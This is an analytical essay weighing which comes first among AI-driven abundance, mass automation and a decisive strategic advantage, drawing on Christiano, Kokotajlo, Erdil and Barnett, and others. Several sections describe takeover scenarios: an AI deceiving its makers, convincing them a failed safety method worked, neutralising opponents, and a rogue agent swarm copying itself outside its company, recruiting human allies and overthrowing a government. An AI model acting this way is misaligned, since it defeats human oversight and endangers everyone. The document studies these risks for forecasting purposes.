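# Which comes first: economic abundance, mass automation, or a decisive strategic advantage from AI?

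## What are the three events, and what does it mean for one to come first?

Advanced AI could change the world in at least three large ways. It could make goods and services so plentiful that most people live far better than they do now (economic abundance). It could take over most of the work people are now paid to do (mass automation). And it could give one government, company, coalition or AI system enough power to dominate everyone else (a decisive strategic advantage). Researchers disagree about which would happen first. The order matters because each event changes the conditions for the others. For example, dominating the world would be a different task if factories and armies were already automated than if people still did most jobs.

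Economic abundance here means that most people can afford several times what they consume today and that necessities are cheap. A bus driver in Lima, for example, would have the housing, medical care and free time of a well-off professional in a rich country, and would spend only a small part of their income on food, rent and power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a much higher standard, with enough material abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Both standards require abundance to be widely shared, so an economy could grow tenfold and still fall short if a few owners took nearly all of the gain.

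Mass automation means that machines in paid use do most of the tasks that earn people wages today. In a hospital, they would read the scans, write up the notes, order the supplies, cook the meals and clean the wards, and a small staff would do the rest. Deciding what counts as "most" requires weighing tasks against each other. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson's long study of how suddenly AI might transform the world, weights each task by its share of everything people earned in 2020, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of mopping. The report covers only cognitive tasks, meaning anything a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, that includes working out where the leak is and what to do about it, but not turning the wrench. Mass automation, as defined here, includes physical tasks too. It need not cause mass unemployment, since people may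 move into kinds of work that nobody pays for today.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A modern air force sent back to the year 1000 would have had one, but it has none today because rivals have their own aircraft and missiles. What counts as decisive depends on the holder's era and situation, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, and domination may require much more than the power to destroy. No state can rule the world today, although several could wreck much of it with nuclear weapons.

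The United States perhaps came closest to a decisive strategic advantage in modern times, between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had an atomic bomb. It did not use that lead to take over the world. Bostrom thinks, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, that many of the things that restrain people in such a position would not restrain an AI system. For instance, people hesitate to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. The event therefore occurs when someone gains the lead, whether or not they ever use it.

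### The capability and the lag

Each of the three events has two dates: the date at which AI becomes able to bring it about, and the later date at which it happens. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, sets up a similar problem in this way. One set of AI capabilities speeds up the economy after some delay, another set costs people their control over AI after some delay, and nothing guarantees that the capabilities or the delays will match. (Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the loss of control could well come years earlier.)

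The difference between the two dates is clearest for automation. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily perform" a task if firms would profit from the engineering and reorganisation involved, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority. AI could readily automate the task once there are also enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. A system able to do half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost none of them if the world had only enough chips to run one copy. When both conditions hold, the world has automation capability, but mass automation follows only when firms put the AI to work. In a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson acknowledges that the model behind these definitions ignores the delay between developing AI and deploying it, so its dates are mainly for automation capability.

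The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that delay in *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate how someone could know exactly when the technology will arrive and still be unsure by a decade when its effects will follow.

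Some of the delay has little to do with technology, so faster research would do little to shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

People with very different expectations of AI agree that a high test score does not make a system equally useful at work. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI advancing quickly, and the writers who regard AI as a "normal technology" both accepted this in a joint piece for Asterisk, but they disagreed about how large the gap is. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, made a similar distinction on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30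 years when models had improved so much in two. Erdil replied that no existing trend line leads to a date for full automation, and pointed to the share of the economy that machines have taken over rather than the quality of the models.

Forecasters who agree about when AI will reach each level of capability can still disagree about which event comes first, because they expect different lags between capability and effect. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will be able to do most paid tasks in 2030, and that by 2032 it will be good enough to give one actor a decisive advantage over all its rivals. One thinks firms will need ten years to adopt the technology, while the leading actor will need one year to turn better AI into power. On that view, the decisive advantage arrives in 2033 and mass automation in 2040. The other thinks firms will need three years, while the leading actor will need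 eight, because it has to build factories and weapons and its rivals will resist. On that view, mass automation arrives in 2033 and the decisive advantage in 2040.

### Faster growth is not yet abundance

Gross world product (GWP) is the world economy's total output in a year. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace GWP would double in about 23 years and quadruple in about 45. At 10% a year it would quadruple in about 15 years, and at 30% in a little over five. So even if growth jumped to 30% tomorrow, most people would be years away from affording several times what they consume now. They would wait longer if the new output were used to build factories and data centres, or went to the owners of the machines.

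Abundance within the next few decades requires a period of faster growth first, so an actor that gains a decisive advantage before growth picks up also gains it before abundance. But an actor could also gain the advantage in the fourth year of a boom, when the economy has visibly sped up but most people are not yet much richer. The claim that the advantage will come before abundance may therefore be true even if the advantage comes well after growth accelerates.

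GWP is also only a rough guide to how capable AI is. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online post, explains that steady progress in AI could show up in the figures suddenly because the part of the economy that AI drives starts out tiny. If this part makes up 1% of output and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%, total growth is 4% in the first year, 5% in the second, 7% in the third, 10% in the fourth and 15% in the fifth, though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout. Output could also stay flat while AI systems became very capable, if regulations kept strong AI out of housing and medicine, a possibility raised in *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*.

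### The possible orders

Three events can follow one another in six orders. They can also arrive together, and some of them may never arrive.

| Order | How it could happen |
| --- | --- |
| Abundance, automation, advantage | AI-aided science makes energy, food and medicine cheap while people still do most jobs. Machines take the jobs later, and one actor pulls ahead last. |
| Abundance, advantage, automation | Goods become cheap early, and one actor pulls ahead while people still do most jobs. |
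| Automation, abundance, advantage | Firms adopt AI quickly, living standards rise for years, and rivals stay level until late. |
| Automation, advantage, abundance | Machines do most of the work, but shortages or narrow ownership keep most people from getting much richer before one actor gains a decisive lead. |
| Advantage, automation, abundance | AI improves quickly inside one organisation before most firms adopt it. The holder then automates the economy and shares the output. |
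| Advantage, abundance, automation | The holder makes goods plentiful and keeps people in paid work for a time. |
| A tie | Two or three events come so close together that nobody can do much between them. |
| One or more never happen | Rivals stay level for good, laws reserve most jobs for people, or a dominant actor shares nothing. |

The orders that begin with a decisive strategic advantage are the hardest to forecast. While many actors compete, a firm that refuses to automate risks losing customers to one that does, so technology and costs give some guide to what comes next. A dominant actor has no such competitor, so the dates of the other two events may depend mostly on what it wants. It may automate everything or nothing, and it may share the output or keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat takeover by an AI system and takeover by the humans who control one as separate dangers, and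 the two could want very different things.

Ties deserve more weight than their single row suggests. In the sequence Alexander considers most likely, AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in 2031, and machines have taken more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year also appears around the late 2030s, and economic output rises sharply between then and the early 2040s. These dates are within a few years of each other, and each is uncertain by much more than that, so small changes in the assumptions would reorder them.

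### Takeoff and the point of no return

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers define fast and slow takeoff differently, which causes a lot of confusion. On Bostrom's scale, which AI Impacts sets out, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if gross world product doubles over some complete four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one year. A six-year transition could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

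Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could automate 100%. The median estimate in the Open Philanthropy summary is three years, with a 10% chance of more than 20. He also distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. A sudden leap in capabilities could have a gradual impact if regulation and caution eased only over decades. Gradual gains in capabilities could also have a sudden impact if regulation kept AI out of the economy until a system forcibly took control.

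The point of no return is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that it may come years before any visible seizure of power. In one of his examples, only weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power, while capabilities improve much faster than safety methods. People in that example pass the point of no return before anyone holds a decisive advantage. Under Alexander's stricter test, people pass it only when they no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Kokotajlo's example would meet this test only if the political deadlock had become irreversible.

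### The bottleneck formula

Even after the lags have passed, more AI may add less to output than its sheer quantity suggests, because something else runs short. A million AI architects cannot house anyone without land, bricks and cranes. Economists often describe such shortages with this formula:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, L is labour (including the work of AI systems) and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. The weight on labour is a, which lies between 0 and 1. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of capital, and output can rise without limit. If it is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarce input limits how high output can rise.

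Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7. An elasticity of 0.7 makes ρ about −0.43. If the two inputs have equal weight and L, K and Y all start at 1, increasing L alone tenfold multiplies output by 2.4, and increasing it a hundredfold multiplies output by 3.7. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, so output approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or about 5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 2.

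The same formula can describe AI research, with L as research effort, K as computing power and Y as the speed of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it this way and reaches a ceiling of about six for the same elasticity, because it rounds ρ to −0.4. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to about 100. Many of these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so nobody has tested the formula anywhere near the quantities of labour that AI might supply.

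The ceiling holds only while K stays fixed. New machines, power plants and chips raise it, and so does better technology. Even a fivefold rise would be enough to meet the threshold for abundance if most people shared in it.

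## Why might a decisive advantage come before the economy speeds up?

Many people expect an economic boom to warn the world before any AI system or its owner becomes strong enough to dominate everyone else. Paul Christiano argued for this in a February 2018 blog post, where he also proposed the doubling test for slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts quotes a passage in which he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

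Christiano reasoned that developers would build very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI. The first might raise growth to 50% a year and the second to 100%, and he guessed that the gap between them would be years rather than months or decades. His argument assumes that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact as human-level AI itself. He thought the history of technology mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

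The argument matters for a decisive advantage because rivals would have the weaker AI too. Christiano thought that even a forerunner of human-level AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. But he expected that by the time such a system existed, slightly weaker systems would already have transformed the world, including its owner's rivals.

Christiano thought the best argument against his view came from evolution. Groups of humans can do vastly more than groups of chimpanzees, although the two species are close relatives. If the last AI before human level were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use to anyone, and the next one would come as a shock. He found the comparison weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

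Whether the world passes his test depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. A commenter under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* imagined AI that can replace people at any work, so that world output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output. Human output also grows a little, so world output more than doubles over those four years and the world passes. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year while human output grows by 3%, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about 12% of human output. World output has risen by about 26% over the previous four years, so the world fails.

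### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the risk from AI could become irreversible before growth picks up. He starts from the claim that faster growth will come from better AI. Space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could in principle speed up the world economy, but he thinks this very unlikely within about twenty years. Robots might do it, but only because AI had become better at seeing, moving and following instructions. So growth will pick up some time after AI gains the abilities that drive it. A point of no return may depend on other abilities and follow them after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two events to happen together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

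Kokotajlo also considers whether the abilities that matter for business, politics and war will all arrive together. If they do, AI would go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply, and growth would probably accelerate shortly after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the abilities that shift power could come before or after those that raise output, so growth figures would be a poor guide to the danger.

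This shows only that the order is uncertain. An early loss of control becomes likely only if power can shift faster than economic output, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why it might. Some involve one actor gaining a decisive advantage, while others involve people losing the ability to reduce the risk even though no one has taken charge.

### Why power could shift faster than output

A decisive advantage might come first because new AI abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems, and prices fall later. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would automate very few jobs, since firms would not use it to replace a clerk. But a single copy might be worth the money if it gave a political faction its power. Many large companies and most states could afford the $365 million a year.

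AI may also be able to help someone gain power before it can speed up a whole economy. Kokotajlo suggests that politics or war may be easier for AI to learn than all the skills needed for faster growth. He offers little evidence for this beyond the fact that AI researchers have often been wrong about which skills would come first.

Kokotajlo also argues that gaining a decisive advantage could take less time than speeding up the world economy. To speed up the economy, companies would have to design and test new products and robots, then build the factories and chip plants to mass-produce them. They would also have to compete with established firms that paid for their plants long ago. This could take several years, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two. Kokotajlo admits that many wars last longer than that, but he suspects that political takeovers can be faster still.

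If its position improves with time, an AI system might at first only need to keep people from stopping it, rather than conquer anyone. Suppose a company trains an AI with a safety method that has failed without anyone noticing. The AI needs to convince the company and the government that the method worked and that the people asking for more safeguards are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. Several AI systems with conflicting aims could share an interest in winning this argument, and Kokotajlo points out that European empires conquered others while fighting among themselves. A company that dismissed the risk could also use obedient AI to win the same argument.

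An AI system would have more people to persuade or get round now than in 2020, when Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. For example, Christiano, who warns publicly about an AI takeover, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Overcoming this opposition may still be quicker than transforming the economy.

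States might also hoard AI. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale. Armies and intelligence agencies would use it, but it would do little for economic growth. Of these mechanisms, hoarding leads most directly to a government holding a decisive advantage. But a state that keeps its AI off the market gives up income that could pay for more chips.

Kokotajlo also lists ways everyone could lose. AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe. Someone might cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. He notes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. Research tools might also improve so quickly that a more dangerous generation of inventions arrives before an earlier one has raised growth.

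### Two futures that the doubling test misreads

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies invent robots and self-driving cars that could raise growth, but need years to deploy them. Meanwhile, a much stronger AI appears, deceives its makers about its aims and quickly neutralises its opponents. Annual growth then jumps from 3% to 300%, without a period at 30% in between. This scenario fails Christiano's test, even though profitable AI products and smaller accidents had been alarming people for years.

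In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly and still has to work around the restrictions people placed on it. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the world passes the test, even though people had lost control before the boom began.

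The second scenario shows that the test can't settle which event comes first on its own, because it compares two speeds of growth and doesn't measure when power changes hands. Even if all of Christiano's reasons for expecting a gradual boom are right, the boom could still come too late to serve as a warning.

### Did Europe dominate the world before growth accelerated?

Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and pushed around many coastal kingdoms they did not rule. He thinks other peoples could by then do little to prevent Western domination. Yet the industrial revolution began only around 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the industrial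 revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replies that if the comparison holds, upheavals like the colonial conquests should come before growth accelerates.

Ships and guns were enough for European states to control the seas and the Americas before economic growth sped up, but they conquered much of Asia and Africa only during the industrial age. In 1700 the Qing, Mughal and Ottoman empires governed a large part of humanity, and no European state was close to conquering them. Britain took most of India between 1757 and 1849, while its own industry was taking off. European states divided up most of Africa after 1880, when world growth had already sped up.

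Growth may also have already been accelerating by 1700. Kokotajlo relies on David Roodman's chart of world output, in which output in 1700 seems to follow the same trend as in antiquity, but growth rates were already rising along that trend. If Roodman's model is run forward, its median projection has output reaching infinity in 2047. On such a path, growth in 1700 was slow by modern standards but faster than it had been centuries earlier. After discussing this with a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appears as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported part of his claim less than he had thought.

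Using the conquests as a model for a decisive advantage has two further problems. Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands, France and Britain fought each other throughout, so Europeans came to dominate much of the world without any single state doing so. It also took them about two centuries from Columbus's first voyage to reach their position in 1700. Cortés was much faster, but thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic helped him. The conquests are therefore good evidence that power can shift a long way while the world economy grows slowly, but weak evidence that one actor could take over the whole world within a few years.

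Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy. He mentions another version, in which computers and the internet correspond to ships and navigation, and AI to the steam engine. The conquest would then be the rise of the big technology companies, which is already under way, and AI would bring the economic growth.

### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo does not consider any of this conclusive. He accepts that the point of no return could come just as growth picks up or years afterwards, and he also finds scenarios like Christiano's plausible.

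According to Kokotajlo's later account of their conversation, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then put each generation of AI to work in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. This reply is strong for software, which a company can send to millions of customers in a day, but weaker for robots and power plants, which someone still has to build.

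In a later online discussion, Christiano gave slow takeoff a 70% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 30%. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how slow takeoff is defined. Read strictly, the definition requires output to eventually double within a year. If an AI system took over and ended the human economy before that, the takeoff would count as fast, however gradually the technology had improved.

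Another objection is that output is a poor measure of AI's abilities. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a typical basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the rest. The basket then costs 55% of its original price. If the same half became 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over 50% of its original price. Growth figures would look almost the same in both cases, yet the AI in the second might be far more dangerous. This makes growth a less reliable indicator of other changes, including large military advantages, than Christiano had hoped.

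Financial markets might give an earlier warning. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* asked whether shares in companies such as Google would rise before output did, because investors would anticipate profits from AI. High share prices would be evidence that investors expected large profits, but little evidence of whether anyone could keep control of the AI systems earning those profits.

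### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano now thinks that AI could be able to seize power very soon. He set out his concerns in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures and, as a private citizen, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*), Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI, which could make the technology improve very quickly.

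In the scenario he described, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of an AI company's own agents goes rogue, gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of copies with superhuman abilities then take control of the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the start of the scenario to a vastly larger version of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. None of the steps in his summary requires an army of robots or a boom in factory building.

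Human helpers could make up for the lack of robots. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took drastic steps to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. This confusion could delay a response while the AI gained strength. The scenario resembles Kokotajlo's idea that an AI system need only neutralise its opponents, but here it does so during an open crisis.

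Christiano estimated the chance of AI capable of a takeover separately from the chance of a takeover. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an actual takeover in the same year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers go full speed without precautions. Superintelligence need not lead to a takeover, since its makers might keep control of it or it might never try. But dividing the 10% by the one in three does not give the chance that superintelligence would take over, because the one in three assumes no slowdown and the 10% does not. Mowshowitz also reports a 50% chance of disaster, with no one-year limit, if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

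Constantin reports that Christiano was swayed partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. Christiano also thinks that AI companies' security is too weak to prevent theft and could take six to 12 months to fix. A company might therefore build the decisive system and have it stolen by a foreign government before either had used it to change the economy.

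These estimates concern what AI could do and who would be in control, not world output, so they do not show that Christiano has changed his mind about the order of events. They are consistent with his earlier view, which gave fast takeoff a 30% chance. One participant in the debate also recalled him saying that human-level AI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

Christiano gives about a 10% chance of a takeover within his one-year window, and such a takeover would come before any four-year doubling of world output. For output to double over the four years to November 2027, it would have had to grow by about 19% a year since late 2023, but it has been growing at around 3%. In the other 90% of cases, growth could still accelerate first.

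### Would the same obstacles slow a takeover?

Some economists expect a long delay between powerful AI and fast growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, an AI system or its owner would have more than a decade to take power before the world economy grew fast enough to double in four years.

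A long delay helps Kokotajlo's case only if a takeover does not face the same obstacles. Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect human-level AI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots, once AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year.

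A low number would slow both the boom and any takeover that needed new weapons, robots or chip plants. If a takeover did need them, growth might come first, as Christiano expected in 2018. But a low number would barely slow a takeover that relied on hacking, persuasion and existing computers. An AI system that could take over this way might do so while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year.

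## Why might mass automation come first?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it transforms science or the economy. They argued this in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, disagreeing with the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had described faster research as the main way AI would help people, for example by curing diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI would spread throughout the economy, but still expected its effect on science to matter most.

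One argument for mass automation coming first is that research adds less to growth than people assume, and research jobs are harder to automate than they look. If so, most firms will earn more by using AI for ordinary work than for research, and AI will be ready for ordinary work sooner. This argument is about growth and technology rather than power, so it puts mass automation before a decisive strategic advantage only if nobody can gain that advantage without an explosion in technology first.

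### How much growth comes from research?

US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity (TFP), the growth left over after economists have counted labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that private research contributed 0.2 points. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 points for public research, using an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth. On these estimates, research explains about 0.4 points a year, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the remaining TFP growth.

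The United States also spends more on capital investment (about $5 trillion a year) than on private R&D (about $1 trillion), roughly in line with what each contributes to productivity. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett reason that anyone who wants to create the most economic value should automate whatever the economy currently pays the most for.

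They put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at about 0.6, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. They estimate that the elasticity for research is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. If these numbers held for large changes, doubling all labour would raise output by 52% and doubling research would raise it by 9%.

Research may be worth more than this, because firms copy each other's discoveries without paying for them. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all TFP growth, an assumption they consider unsupported, estimates by Bloom and colleagues would imply an elasticity of about 0.3, only half that of labour. This is a good reply to the claim that research already drives most growth, but research is hard to separate from everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute most past TFP growth to machines becoming more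 productive, which itself depended on people designing better machines.

A bigger problem is that these figures come from decades when people did the research and the number of researchers grew slowly, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if AI increased research effort a hundredfold. Output would rise by about 74% with an elasticity of 0.12 and quadruple with 0.3. Nobody has observed an increase in research effort close to that size, so either estimate could be badly wrong. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that only automated all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that this would be AI's most valuable use.

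Whether AI workers raise output more by doing research or other jobs depends on how many there are. If a country gained enough to do as much work as all its researchers, using them to double its research would eventually raise output by about 9% on Erdil and Barnett's estimate, provided that laboratories and equipment keep up. Using them in other jobs would add only about 5% to the country's labour and raise output by 3%. Research is therefore the better use while AI workers are scarce. But if there were enough to match the whole workforce, output would rise by 52% if they did other jobs and 44% if they all did research, because research runs into diminishing returns.

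Firms might still put scarce AI workers into ordinary jobs, because most of the benefits of research go to others. Erdil and Barnett's case is therefore stronger as a forecast of what most companies will do than as an account of what AI could do for growth.

### Why research may be hard to automate

People tend to think of a job as its best-known task. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil gave the example of travel agents, who spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels. A machine that does this well would leave most of the job undone.

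Erdil and Barnett apply the same reasoning to science. They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged which ones needed only abstract reasoning, meaning skill with language, logic or mathematics. Six did, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures did. The other four were handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, directing studies and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required physical presence or complex use of a computer.

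To replace a researcher completely, AI would have to operate ordinary software, work with a team, finish long projects and handle equipment. A system that could do all this could also do many routine jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect a large share of those jobs to be automated before researchers are completely replaced.

Some of their judgements are debatable. They count planning and directing studies as more than abstract reasoning, but people do much of that work at a desk, and an AI agent could do it without a robot. They also don't do the same analysis for ordinary jobs. A nurse's work is at least as physical as a medical scientist's, and Erdil's point about travel agents applies to nearly every occupation. The task argument is a good reason to expect laboratory science to change later than office work, but a weak reason to expect it to change later than nursing or plumbing.

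AI could also greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers. Erdil and Barnett doubt this because software libraries, AI coding tools and better laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. Critics reply that people still did the remaining steps, and that human limits determined how fast research could go. A scientist takes decades to train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. If AI took over the last of the steps that people still do, progress might speed up far more than it did when machines took over the earlier ones.

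### Job losses as a warning

Erdil and Barnett predict waves of highly disruptive automation before AI greatly speeds up economic growth, medicine or technology. Jobs would disappear over several years or even decades. Growth would accelerate later, perhaps to ten times its current rate or more, as the larger economy reinvested its output.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the public will have plenty of warning before AI can transform the world, because many voters will already have lost a job to it or know someone who has. They expect public opinion to shift profoundly. Job losses would be a more useful warning than the economic boom that Christiano expected in 2018, because people would notice them well before world output doubled.

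But a wave of job losses is much less than mass automation. If machines took over every call centre, translation agency and bookkeeping office, millions of people would lose their jobs, yet people would still do most paid tasks. So the warning could arrive on time, and a decisive advantage could still come before mass automation.

### Does AI research escape the task argument?

AI researchers write code, run experiments on chips and study the results, all of which they can do at a computer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview (*Ryan Greenblatt*) that AI is especially good at this work because AI companies are trying very hard to make it so.

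The companies can also check the work cheaply. For example, a company could ask a model to train a much smaller one on eight chips, measure how well the small model performs, and reward the large model for doing better next time. A researcher trying to halve training time can see when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is to being finished. Improvements tend to add up, so AI could make progress through many small gains. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and to beat people at every job around 2033.

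Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubted that quick tests could teach a model to come up with new ways of thinking. He mentioned scaling laws, the formulas for predicting how a model will improve with more data and computing power. Greenblatt replied that the important ideas in AI are shallow compared with those in mathematics. He thought AI mainly lacked researchers' feel for which experiments are likely to work, and that it was improving. He thought AI could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, but added that such researchers are not much help.

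Patel himself later argued for a similar position in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including his video editor's job. But he expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to produce AI that is good at most things, because methods in this field transfer so well across tasks. For instance, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. If Patel is right, there may never be a long period when AI can do most ordinary jobs but not AI research.

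One reason mass automation might come first is that most jobs are hard to learn without practice. An AI company has detailed records of its own research but few of how a hospital ward or a building site works. If AI can learn these jobs only by doing them, firms would have to use it widely before it became generally capable, much as Erdil and Barnett expect. Patel replies that the data used to train language models has improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate more of it, and that AI could take over that work. His evidence comes from public collections of training text, so it may not apply to skills that nobody has written down.

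Erdil, Barnett and their colleague Tamay Besiroglu took a different view of computer work in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), written at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs. They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon without eliminating most programming jobs. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, already write nearly all machine code, yet the number of software engineers has grown. With AI writing most of the code, engineers would spend more of their time deciding what to build, testing it and coordinating with other teams.

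Automatic tests can show whether a program works, but they are much worse at showing whether it will be easy to maintain, or whether it is what a customer wanted when their request was vague. Replacing engineers altogether would therefore take AI that can do nearly everything people do at a computer. Erdil and his co-authors conclude that software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs to be partly automated and one of the last to be fully automated.

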